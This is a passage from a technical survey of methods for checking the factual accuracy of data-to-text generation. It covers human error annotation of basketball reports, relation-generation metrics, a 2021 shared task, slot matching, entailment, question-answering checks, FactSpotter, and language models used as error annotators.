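The reports contained 418 errors in total, or about 20 each. The most accurate report had seven. Thomson and Reiter estimated that a publishable sports story would have to contain fewer than one error.

To qualify as annotators, candidates on Mechanical Turk had to find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 who took the test, ten made no effort and four failed. One of the four who passed dropped out, and the other three annotated all 21 reports. Each annotator earned $8 per report, so paying all three cost about $30 per report with Amazon's fees.

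An error went on the final list if at least two of the three annotators marked it. Their agreement on the categories was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Most disagreements seem to have arisen because one annotator overlooked an error.

Annotators can sometimes correct a sentence in more than one way. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but these are Solomon Hill's figures. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators were told to make as few corrections as possible, which here means changing the name. This rule doesn't help much when almost everything in a sentence is wrong. For example, one generated sentence gave the Suns "a 118-0 record" in a playoff series, although the game wasn't a playoff game.

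Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan later checked the annotators' work on a larger set of 90 reports with 1,836 listed errors. They sent every error without complete agreement back to four checkers, and only 37 failed to get a majority. Each annotator had found between 82 and 87 percent of the confirmed errors, and any two together at least 95 percent. These figures are slightly too high because the list is made up of errors the annotators themselves found, but they still give a good idea of what an automatic method has to match.

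The procedure also works for other material. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan tried it on baseball reports, German basketball reports and sentences about Wikipedia tables, where they gave dates their own category. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) applied similar categories to sentences about election tables. A typical word error was "won" in a sentence about a candidate who had lost.

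### Relation generation finds one error in four

Thomson and Reiter then tested RG against their list of errors found by annotators. They used the extended extractor that also recognises weekdays and each team's next opponent, and picked the best three networks of each kind from many training runs. Recall here is the share of listed errors that RG flagged, and precision is the share of errors flagged by RG that were on the list.

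| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 34.3% | 57.1% |
| Name | 38.8% | 75.5% |
| All others | none reported | |

RG found roughly 104 of the 418 errors. It could not find word or context errors, because every record it checks pairs a name with a number, a weekday or another name. But it also missed most of the number and name errors, which it is supposed to find. More than two in five of the number errors it reported were not on the list.

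Thomson and Reiter had already been lenient by counting it as a match when the annotators marked one wrong name and RG reported several wrong numbers for the same mistake.

These recall figures are much lower than the extractor's 60 to 80 percent recall for facts in human reports, but the latter measures how many true facts the extractor finds. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan argue that RG misses invented facts because the extractor has only learned to recognise facts that match the tables. This is probably part of the explanation, although the networks can recognise a wrong number of points from the word "points" next to it. They learn to ignore figures from other games, so they will also ignore some invented figures in similar wording.

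Other errors do not correspond to any record. For example, the generators almost always misused the term "double-double", which RG cannot check because it contains no number.

Half-time scores are missing too. In one generated report, the Toronto Raptors outscored the Miami Heat 64–52 in the first half. The tables give each team's points by quarter, so a program could check the claim by adding the first two quarters, but RG only looks up single values. Wang's rule-based extractor includes records for half-time scores, so this omission is fairly easy to fix.

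Totals over several games are harder to check. Another report credited Miami's Hassan Whiteside with 37 points in his last two games, when he had scored 33. Neither the generator nor RG had the figures for the earlier game. A database such as SportSett:Basketball could supply them.

### Correct records in false sentences

A better extractor would still miss errors like the claim that the Heat forced 20 turnovers, where the record is correct but the sentence is false. Wang points out that all the extractive metrics check a record's entity and type but not the meaning of the surrounding text.

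He gives several other examples. In one, the Rockets get off to a quick start by outscoring the Nuggets 21–31. In another, Dirk Nowitzki leads the Mavericks in scoring with 22 points, and shortly afterwards his teammate JJ Barea finishes with 32. To find the second error, a program would have to treat "led" as a claim about all the players on the team and compare their scores.

Context errors are even harder to detect, because each statement in the text may be literally true. For example, one text says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points, then that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but he scored them against the Grizzlies, and a reader will assume he played for them. The table lists Thomas's real team, but the text never says that he played for the Grizzlies. A checker would first have to infer that claim from the word "added" and the previous sentence.

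In 60 of the annotated reports, 50 of the 51 context errors involved players. Most of them misled the reader about which team a player was on, a mistake that a human who follows basketball notices immediately.

### The 2021 shared task

Thomson and Reiter wanted cheaper methods that matched their annotators' results closely, so they organised a competition and reported its results in *Generation Challenges* (2021). The teams received 60 annotated reports for training, and the organisers tested their methods on another 30, which contained 622 mistakes.

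*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) set out how to match a team's reported mistakes with the annotators' list. For the overall scores, a reported mistake counts as correct if it overlaps with a listed one, even if the two are in different categories. A method could therefore earn credit for marking "a game-high" as a wrong number when the annotators had marked "game-high" as a wrong word.

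A joint team from Charles University in Prague and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona had the best automatic method. RG turns text into records, but this method goes the other way and turns the records into text. Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe three steps:

1. A rule-based generator writes out the facts about the game in simple sentences. It includes many facts that have to be worked out from the tables, such as who won the first half or who had a double-double.
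2. For each sentence of the report, a program picks up to 40 of these fact sentences that are closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model reads the selected facts and the report sentence, and labels each word as correct or as one of the error types.

In their example, the report lists DeMarre Carroll with 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal. The closest fact sentences list Patrick Patterson with the same statistics except with no steals, and state that Carroll did not play. The model can use these to mark Carroll's name and the steal as errors. It needs no list of record types. It can also find some wrong words, because the fact sentences include comparisons and other derived facts.

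In *Automatic verification of data summaries*, Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti (2021) of Eurecom, a French research institute, treated the task as fact-checking. They wanted a generic method that would require little work from its users. Their program works much like RG. It finds a claim such as "18 points", adds the name of the player said to have scored them, and looks up the result in the game data.

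Garneau and Lamontagne (2021), of Laval University in Quebec, combined a program with a human annotator in *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*. The program checks names and numbers with two simple rules. It marks a name if it isn't in the box score, and a number if it matches no cell for a name in the same sentence. For other errors, a classifier marks words that often appear in errors, without using the data. The annotator then goes through the report and corrects the marks.

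The fourth team, from the National Institute of Japanese Literature, applied rules to names and words, used a classifier to predict which statistic each number represents, and used a program to link pronouns to names.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Recall: names | Numbers | Words | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, with human | 84.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Charles-UPF | 69.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 51.4% | 0 |
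| Japanese Literature | 52.3% | 49.4% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 35.0% | 0 |
| Laval, program only | 50.3% | 33.4% | 59.4% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 0 |
| Eurecom | 8.0% | 31.1% | 0 | 20.5% | 1.4% | 0 |

The Charles-UPF method found about twice the share of name and number errors that RG found in the earlier test. The two tests used different reports, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

Much of the advantage came from the annotated reports. Kasner and colleagues also trained versions of their model only on artificial errors, which they made by swapping names and changing numbers in human reports. On the development data, the submitted version had a recall of 61 percent, but the same version without the annotated reports had 17 percent. The best recall with artificial errors alone was 34 percent, at a precision of 43 percent. RG, which also needs no annotated errors, found about 25 percent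 of all errors in its own test, so the new design was not clearly better without the annotated reports. At $30 each, 60 annotated reports cost about $1,800, and a new subject would need its own set, as well as new rules for writing the facts.

Garneau and Lamontagne's procedure took one annotator 10 to 15 minutes per report, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for each of three annotators in the original procedure. It is unclear how much of the time saved was due to the program, since nobody did the same work without its marks. The annotator was new to basketball and improved noticeably with practice, with recall rising from 66 percent on the training reports, which came first, to 84 percent on the test reports. Recall on the test reports was about as high as that of one screened annotator working alone, though precision was lower.

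### Mistakes that every automatic method missed

Between them, the automatic methods found 538 of the 622 mistakes. Thomson and Reiter sorted the 84 that every method missed by the kind of sentence they were in.

| Kind of sentence | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield gets credit for Eric Gordon's 29 points |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets start quickly by outscoring the Kings 28–28 |
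| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore is "the only other Net" to reach ten points |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 | An average over earlier games |
| Groups of players | 6 | A wrongly described duo |

The McLemore sentence makes several claims. For it to be true, he must have played for the Nets and scored at least ten points. Any other Nets player who scored that many must already have appeared in the report, and there must be at least one such player. The last two claims depend on the rest of the report, so a program that reads one sentence at a time cannot check them. The Charles-UPF method has this limitation, and Kasner and colleagues suggested giving their model the surrounding sentences. They also had few context errors to train it on.

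Word, context and uncheckable errors made up 45 percent of these missed errors, compared with 30 percent of all errors. Errors in ordinary numbers made up 8 percent of those missed, compared with 33 percent overall. Thomson and Reiter warned that the kinds of errors that were missed may become a larger share of all errors as generators improve.

The 90 annotated reports provide some evidence of this. Rebuffel's system made 4.67 number errors per report, fewer than half of the conditional copy model's 10.33, but it made 1.13 context errors per report, compared with 0.17. A metric that checks only names and numbers would reflect the drop in number errors but not the rise in context errors.

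### Ranking systems with an incomplete metric

Thomson and Reiter write that RG would be useful even if it found only wrong names and numbers, as long as it found them reliably and its users understood its limits. RG is not yet that reliable, since it misses more than 60 percent of these errors. But a developer often only needs to know which of two systems is better, and a metric can show that without finding errors as reliably.

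Suppose a system makes $E$ errors per report, and the metric finds a share $r$ of them and adds $F$ false alarms. It then reports

$$D = rE + F$$

errors. If $r$ and $F$ are the same for two systems, the one with fewer real errors will have the lower $D$, even if $r$ is only 0.25. With no false alarms and $r = 0.25$, a system with 16 errors per report would get a $D$ of 4 and a system with 20 would get 5. But if the metric found 35 percent of the first system's errors, perhaps because it wrote in a plainer style, $D$ would be 5.6 and the better system would appear worse. The smaller the real difference, the less it takes to reverse the ranking.

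The annotated reports allow a rough comparison between RG and human checkers. The published RG scores imply about 8.0 wrong records per report for the conditional copy model and 4.9 for the planning model, while the annotators found 24.3 and 18.8 errors per report. RG therefore ranks the two models correctly but overestimates the improvement, with a drop of 39 percent compared with 23 percent in the annotators' counts.

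Wang's own reading of reports also agrees with RG. His extra training task, which raised the planning model's RG precision by more than a point, also reduced the share of sentences with a wrong claim from 11.8 to 8.9 percent in reports on 30 games. However, the difference is fewer than ten sentences, so it could be due to chance.

RG does much worse at comparing machines with people. Excluding uncheckable statements, the human reports averaged 1.6 errors each and the planning model's averaged 17.9, about eleven times as many. Yet the share of failed lookups was 8 percent for the human reports and 12.5 percent for the planning model's. Sportswriters do make mistakes (one gave a player 43 minutes instead of 34), but many of their failed lookups must come from the extractor misreading correct sentences. Several neural systems have scored above the human reports, but these tests give no support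 for concluding that those systems are more accurate than sportswriters.

Few researchers can afford to have people check many reports, so chance can affect the results. In the first 21 reports, the annotators found slightly more errors per report for the planning model than for the conditional copy model, 20.9 against 20.3. With 30 reports from each system, the planning model was clearly better. Each system's reports also covered different games, which adds to the uncertainty. RG can score all 728 test reports at almost no cost, so chance has much less effect on its averages. Small human studies are still normal. In the 2026 evaluation of *Tree-of-Text*, three annotators compared reports on ten games from each of three datasets.

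False alarms matter more as generators improve. In Thomson and Reiter's test, RG flagged about five real errors and three false ones per report. If a system made only one error per report, and the other rates stayed the same, RG would find that error a quarter of the time and still flag about three false ones. Nearly all the variation in its scores would then come from the extractor. Thomson and Reiter suggest a target of 0.1 errors for a sports report and less than 0.001 for a medical report used to support a doctor's decisions. At those rates, RG scores could not distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.

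## Checks by slot matching, entailment and question answering

Few researchers used RG outside basketball, since every new subject needs its own extractor. Those who worked on other subjects compared texts with data in other ways, mostly on E2E and WebNLG, two data sets of short texts.

Crowd workers wrote the roughly 51,000 restaurant descriptions in E2E. Each comes with a list of up to eight attributes, or slots, such as the restaurant's name, food, price range and area. WebNLG takes its facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (The Myth of Sisyphus, author, Albert Camus), and each text describes one to seven triples. WebNLG is far more varied, with 411 predicates and 3,622 entities against 7 and 78 in E2E, according to *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026).

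In both data sets, a text should state every input fact and nothing else, so a missing fact is always an error. A basketball report, by contrast, is meant to omit about 600 of its 628 input records.

### Slot matching

A slot-matching program has a list of patterns for each slot. For the area slot, one pattern might look for "riverside" or "by the river", and another for "city centre". The program notes which values it finds in a text, compares them with the input, and computes the slot error rate (SER):

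$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

One E2E input has seven slots. It describes Cotto, a coffee shop in the riverside area near The Portland Arms, with English food, prices under £20 and a low customer rating. A crowd worker placed Cotto in the city centre and left out the price. That makes one wrong slot and one missing slot, so the SER is 2/7, or 29 percent. Another worker gave the price as £20 instead of less than £20. The program's patterns did not recognise this wording, so it counted the price as missing even though the text stated one.

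In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) ran such a program on all the human descriptions in E2E and measured an average SER of about 16 percent. An earlier manual check had found that about 40 percent of the descriptions omitted or added something. The figures are compatible because a description with one wrong slot out of six counts as a faulty text in the manual check but has an SER of only 17 percent.

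To find out whether these faults caused generators to make errors, Dušek and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the human descriptions and changed the inputs to match, since a program can correct a list of slots much more easily than it can rewrite a sentence. They then trained the same generators, including TGen and SC-LSTM, once on the original pairs and once on the cleaned pairs, and tested them on the original test inputs. TGen is an encoder-decoder model with a reranker, which chooses the candidate text that seems to fit the input best. SC-LSTM learns to track which slots it still has to mention.

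| Generator | SER, original training data | SER, cleaned training data | BLEU, original | BLEU, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | 15.94% | 0.97% | 63.37 | 65.87 |
| TGen | 4.27% | 0.12% | 66.41 | 66.24 |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% | 39.11 | 38.52 |

Cleaning the data helped TGen more than the reranker did. Using both cut SER by 97 percent but hardly changed BLEU. SC-LSTM gained little, and Dušek and colleagues suspected it had more basic trouble with this data set.

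The same program cleaned the training data and scored the results, so a gap in its patterns could have hidden errors in both the data and the outputs. Dušek and colleagues therefore checked 400 of TGen's outputs by hand, 100 for each of four versions of the training data, and found that the program had made only two mistakes. They counted 22 missing slots in the 100 texts from the generator trained on the original data, and none in the 100 from the generator trained on the fully cleaned data.

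They found no added or wrong slots in any of the 400 texts. In basketball, by contrast, most complaints were about false statements. Part of the difference must come from the task, because only E2E treats every absent fact as an error. The training texts also contributed. TGen's SER fell to 0.53 percent when the researchers corrected only the inputs whose descriptions omitted something, but it was still 3.09 percent when they corrected only for added facts.

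Slot matching works less well on human writing. The program got 39 of 200 human descriptions at least partly wrong, because people use more varied wording than generators do. For instance, it failed to recognise "for all the family" as a sign that a restaurant was family-friendly. It also has no slot for a claim such as "beautiful restaurant", so it ignores such claims even when nothing in the data supports them.

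Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, objected that slot patterns are hard to extend to new subjects or languages and work poorly when a value does not appear word for word in the text. They instead trained a classifier using texts they had damaged automatically, for example by deleting the shortest sentence or inserting one from another text. When experts judged the results, the classifier was between 4.2 and 14.2 percent more accurate than the hand-written checks. Slot matching still remained in use, and *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) used it to score every output on three data sets, which would have been too much work for human annotators.

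### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. A model trained to recognise entailment takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, and that it does neither (neutral).

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used an existing model of this kind, a version of RoBERTa, without training it further. Their method has three steps:

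1. A template turns each triple into a short sentence.
2. To find omissions, the model takes the generated text as the premise and each of these sentences in turn as the hypothesis.
3. To find ungrounded statements, it takes all the fact sentences together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis.

A text passes a test if entailment is the most probable of the three answers. Suppose the data contain two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and a system writes "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

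| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Ungrounded statement |

Both verdicts are right, but the model assigns an oddly high probability to contradiction, even though nothing in the sentence rules out that Blue Spice is a pub. This may be because it associates pubs with adults. The high score does no harm here, since the method only checks whether entailment is the most probable label, but it means that the method cannot rely on the contradiction score to tell a wrong value from a missing one. A text that wrongly put Blue Spice in the city centre would probably fail both checks, as an omission and as an ungrounded statement.

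On WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner compared the verdicts with crowd workers' ratings of 2,230 generated texts, and the two agreed in 77.5 percent of cases. On E2E, they compared the verdicts with those of a slot-matching program, and in 93.3 percent of cases the two agreed on whether a text was correct.

Neither standard used to judge the entailment check was very reliable, so the researchers read 100 disagreements from each data set. The check had been right in 42 of the WebNLG cases and 45 of the E2E cases. If that sample was typical, and the check was right wherever it agreed with the standard, its real accuracy on WebNLG was about 87 percent. Crowd workers had often marked down true sentences for being clumsy.

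Many of the remaining mistakes came from the templates. One template turned the language of Aenir, a novel, into "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", which makes Aenir sound like a country. The model then rejected the correct sentence that Aenir is written in English. It also rejected "adult only" as a description of a restaurant that is not family-friendly, although this wording is generally accepted in E2E. It handled "for all the family" correctly, and it seems to have flagged the unsupported word "beautiful".

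The entailment check depends on good templates even in a simple domain. On 400 generated restaurant texts that experts had annotated, it was right about 97.8 percent of the time with eight hand-written templates, but only 83.3 percent with a single template for all facts ("The *predicate* of *subject* is *object*"). The slot-matching program was right 99.5 percent of the time on the same texts.

The method names each omitted fact, but it gives only a single verdict for the whole text on whether it contains ungrounded statements. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, instead trained an entailment model to estimate precision, the share of the text's facts that are in the data, and recall, the share of the data's facts that are in the text. In their example, the data gives the astronaut Alan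 Bean's date of birth, birthplace and degree. A text that gives his birthplace and adds that he was on the Apollo 12 mission has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. They trained the model to predict these scores using WebNLG texts paired with altered data. It estimates how much of a text is ungrounded but does not show which part.

### Asking questions

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) checks a generated text against its input data by generating and answering questions. One program generates questions from the data, and another tries to answer them from the text. If the text omits a fact, a question about that fact should be unanswerable. The method then generates questions from the text and tries to answer them from the data, which should reveal ungrounded statements.

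Programs that ask and answer questions about ordinary text already existed, but few could read tables or triples. Rebuffel and colleagues created training data for this task without writing questions by hand. They used an existing program to generate questions and answers from the human-written descriptions in a data-to-text corpus. Each description comes with its data, so they could pair the questions with that data and train new programs to ask and answer questions about triples.

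In one example, the data list James Craig Watson as the discoverer of the asteroid 101 Helena and peritonitis as the cause of his death. A bad system garbled his name and wrote that he died in California. From this text, the program produced the question "Where did james patson die?" The data contain no answer, so the score was 0. From a correct text, the program produced the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" and found the right answer in the data, so the score was 1.

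Exact matching would be too strict for comparing answers, because a table may have "France" where the text has "French". Rebuffel and colleagues used BERTScore instead. That probably makes the method weaker on numbers, since BERTScore treats 23 and 32 as similar words, and a wrong number of points could receive much of the score that the right one would.

The table shows how well several metrics correlated with human ratings of meaning, multiplied by 100.

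| Metric | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.4 | 8.1 |
| BERTScore | 60.8 | 8.1 |
| PARENT, which also uses the table | 64.0 | 9.5 |
| Questions about the reference text | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| Questions about the data (Data-QuestEval) | 73.5 | 18.2 |

Asking about the data worked slightly better than asking about the reference, which fits the finding that many references do not match their tables. The correlation of 18.2 was the only statistically significant one on WikiBio, which has larger tables and noisier texts, but it is very weak. Training the question programs on restaurant data instead made little difference on WebNLG (71.5), but the correlation on WikiBio was no longer significant.

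Soto Martinez and colleagues add that the method is slow and can generate questions unrelated to the input. It has still been used to filter training data. In *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a collection of about six million texts with machine-made triples and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3. The filter removed less than 2 percent of the pairs. They took this to mean that the triples were good, but it could also mean that the threshold was easy to pass.

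### One triple at a time

*FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) uses a small language model, trained as a classifier, to check one input triple at a time. The model reads the triple and the text and returns the probability that the text expresses the triple. The text's score is the average over all its input triples, and any triple with a probability below 0.5 counts as missing.

The training examples come from existing pairs of data and text. The triple about Camus, paired with "The Myth of Sisyphus was written by Albert Camus", is a positive example. Changing the author in the triple to Simone de Beauvoir makes a negative example, as does cutting the sentence off after "written". The classifier performed best when about 90 percent of its negative examples had an altered triple and 10 percent had altered text.

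FactSpotter correctly classified 99.1 percent of test examples of the same kind for the 2017 version of WebNLG and 95.2 percent for the 2020 version. Real errors can be harder to recognise than a swapped author, so the comparison with human ratings is more informative. Across the 16 systems in the 2020 WebNLG competition, FactSpotter had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of how fully the texts covered the data, compared with 0.53 for BLEU.

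FactSpotter also had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings of relevance, which measure whether a text avoids adding facts. This is more surprising, because FactSpotter only checks for triples in the input and so cannot detect an added fact. The likely explanation is that the systems that left out more facts also added more, since the human ratings of coverage and relevance had a correlation of 0.93. FactSpotter would give a high score to a new system that covered every input fact but added many others.

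Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier during generation, to favour words that help express a triple not yet covered. This raised FactSpotter scores, as expected when a system optimises the measure used to evaluate it. They therefore read the 20 WebNLG 2020 texts whose scores had risen most. Twelve had become more accurate, three were only reworded, and five still had errors.

### How they compare with extraction

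| Check | Work for a new subject | What it can locate | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record extraction | Record types, matching rules and a newly trained extractor | The false record | Only facts that the reference text includes (CS recall) |
| Slot matching | Patterns for every slot and its values | The missing or wrong slot | Yes |
| Entailment | A template for each predicate | Each omitted fact, but not the ungrounded words | Yes |
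| Data-QuestEval | Pairs of data and text for training | The question with a bad answer | Yes, in principle |
| FactSpotter | Pairs of data and text for training | The triple not expressed | Yes |

Entailment needs the least preparation, since the model itself requires no training. It also detects omissions well. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used the older methods as baselines on E2E in 2026, entailment detected 90 percent of the texts with a missing fact, while Data-QuestEval detected only 14 percent. FactSpotter detected 98 percent but raised many false alarms.

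Omissions matter less than they did, however. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) examines texts that two models generated from the same 110 WebNLG inputs. T5-large, an older model that the researchers trained on WebNLG, left out at least one triple in 11 texts. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent model prompted with three examples, did so in one. But nine of Nemotron's texts added plausible details that the data did not support, compared with three of T5-large's. Slot matching and FactSpotter are of little help in detecting such additions, and entailment can flag a text that contains one but can't identify the added detail.

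Automatic checks are also well below human accuracy on short texts. In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) reported that trained automatic methods were correct on about three quarters of unseen cases. They also tested 29 other ways of comparing data with text, and none correlated with human ratings above 0.73.

### Reports on hundreds of records

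Extraction's advantage is clearest when the input is long. An extractor finds the few dozen records in a basketball report and looks each one up in the table, so it hardly matters whether the table has 60 records or 600.

FactSpotter would have to score all 628 records, and about 600 would get a low score because the writer had left them out. If the report gave Howard 32 points instead of 23, the record (Dwight Howard, points, 23) would also get a low score, and this error would look the same as the hundreds of harmless omissions. Slot matching would have trouble because the same numbers recur in a box score. Its patterns would have to connect each number with a player and a statistic to determine whose five rebounds a sentence reports, as the extractor does.

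Dušek and Kasner did not test their method on such texts. For tasks where the generator selects its content, they recommend checking only for ungrounded statements, unless one knows which facts it selected. Even that check would be difficult, because 628 facts written out as sentences come to several thousand words, and RoBERTa accepts only about 500 tokens at a time. A single verdict would also be of little use for the generated reports in which annotators found about 20 errors each, because a report with only one error would get the same verdict.

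In theory, questions generated from the text suit long tables better, because the answer to a question such as "How many points did Howard score?" doesn't depend on how many records the report leaves out. But the program still has to find the answer in the table, and Data-QuestEval was weak even on WikiBio, whose tables average about 12 entries and have at most 86.

A year later, Kasner and Dušek's system for the 2021 basketball competition avoided the length limit by checking each sentence against a small selection of facts. Unlike the entailment check, it needed annotated reports for training.

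## Language models as checkers of data-to-text output

Unlike the checks described so far, a general language model does not need patterns, templates or training examples for each new subject. A developer can put the data, the generated text and a list of error types into one prompt and ask for every error. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further on examples of a single task) to return a list of labelled facts.

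### Asking a general model to mark errors

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, tested the prompted design on 1,200 generated texts, which were short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and soccer reports. They used newly downloaded data so that the checkers could not have been trained on the texts.

The task is similar to the one Thomson and Reiter gave their basketball annotators, but the six categories are different, and the checker also gives a reason for each span of text it marks.

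| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | The data say something else |
| Not checkable | The data neither confirm the statement nor rule it out |
| Misleading | The statement is technically true but distorts the context |
| Incoherent | The phrasing is unnatural or does not fit the rest of the text |
| Repetitive | The text has already said this |
| Other | Any other problem |

The prompt contains the same guidelines that human annotators received. One guideline allows a forecast to round 10.71 °C to 11 °C. The model returns its reason, the exact words it flags and the error category, and a program then finds those words in the text.

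Without the guidelines, agreement between Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and the researchers' own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Telling the model to reason step by step lowered it to 0.09, because the model then produced arguments for leaving real errors unmarked.

Song and colleagues used the same design in 2026 to count errors by GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and other generators. Their prompt has four categories and includes a sample annotation. The sample marks "popular" as not checkable and flags "used to be" in a description of an actor because it suggests that the actor is dead. Looking up extracted records would reveal neither problem.

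### Agreement with people

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, which only 50 of 230 candidates did. The agreement score, F1, measures how much two sets of spans overlap. If one annotator marks "on Wednesday" (12 characters) and another marks only "Wednesday" (9 characters), the overlap covers 9/12 of the first span and all of the second, so F1 is 0.86. If they assign the spans different categories, F1 is 0.

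The researchers also judged 18 annotations from each model, three per category, without seeing which model had made them.

| Model | Version | Overlap with crowd workers (F1) | Texts with no error marked | Correct annotations out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.21 | 5% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.18 | 7% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | January 2025 | 0.23 | 44% | 11 |
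| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 0.28 | 29% | 12 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.33 | 36% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.30 | 23% | 7 |

An overlap of 0.33 is about what two crowd workers reached with each other. The seven researchers reached only 0.44 on 12 texts that they had all annotated.

The crowd workers' annotations were no better than the models'. The researchers judged 49 of 108 human annotations fully correct, compared with 52 of the models' 108. Including those that were partly correct or had the wrong category, 79 of the models' annotations and 70 of the crowd workers' identified a real problem. These proportions may not hold in ordinary use, because the models' sample gave rare categories as much weight as common ones.

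Some of the models' mistakes were matters of convention, such as marking a rounded value as an error. Others were clear misreadings. One model wrote that the data contained no wind speeds when they did, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a span as an error but wrote in its explanation that the span agreed with the data.

Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. The model took 22 seconds per text, compared with 129 for the crowd workers. At the model's price, a developer can afford to check every output of every version of a system. Marking spans does not suit omissions, because a missing fact has no span in the text.

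Other comparisons with people are less favourable to the models. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) measured the same kind of overlap in two sets of annotations. In one set, the second person's overlap with the first was 0.20, while GPT-4o's was 0.09 and Gemma 3's (March 2025) was 0.07. In the other, GPT-4o's was 0.15 and the second person's was 0.11. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

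Human annotations are an unreliable standard because people overlook errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) started with news summaries whose errors people had already described. They had a language model propose further errors and checked the proposals themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries that people had passed as correct were found to contain at least one error.

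Kasner and colleagues advise developers to test a prompted checker on a sample that experts have annotated. The sample should also exclude examples used to adjust the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues adjusted their own checker's prompt on 540 labelled examples and warn that it may agree with people more often on those examples than on new ones. They labelled another 108 after they finished adjusting the prompt.

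### Training a model to return labelled facts

A list of marked spans shows where a text goes wrong, but it does not show which input facts the text got right or left out. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues built a metric called XQDT that accounts for every fact on both sides. Its input is a set of triples and a text. A fine-tuned language model returns a list of triples, each with one of four labels:

- A **correct** triple is in the data, and the text states it accurately.
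- An **incorrect** triple is in the data, but the text gets one of its three parts wrong or swaps subject and object.
- An **omitted** triple is in the data, but the text does not state it.
- An **extra** triple is in the text but not in the data.

A badly distorted fact counts as omitted. If the data contain "Paris is the capital of France" and the text contains "Berlin is the capital of Germany", two of the fact's three parts differ, which is too many to treat the second statement as an incorrect version of the first.

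Let $C$, $I$, $O$ and $E$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect, omitted and extra triples. Then

$$P = \frac{C}{C + E + I}, \qquad R = \frac{C}{C + O + I}.$$

An incorrect triple lowers both the precision $P$ and the recall $R$.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a short text about Marie Curie. It says that she was born in Krakow in 1867, moved to Paris, researched radioactivity and discovered radium with her husband, Pierre Curie. The data contain five triples.

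| Triple | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw) | Data | Incorrect |
| (Marie Curie, discovered, radium) | Data | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867) | Data | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, field, radioactivity) | Data | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, death year, 1934) | Data | Omitted |
| (Marie Curie, moved to, Paris) | Text | Extra |
| (Marie Curie, husband, Pierre Curie) | Text | Extra |

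Precision is 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.50, recall is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60, and F1 is 0.55. This precision is similar to relation generation precision, but it uses no fixed list of record types.

### Errors made to order

Training such a model takes thousands of texts with labelled errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues generated these automatically from WebNLG and the cleaned version of E2E, where data and text mostly agree. They usually introduced errors by changing the data, and they kept the wording of the texts the same.

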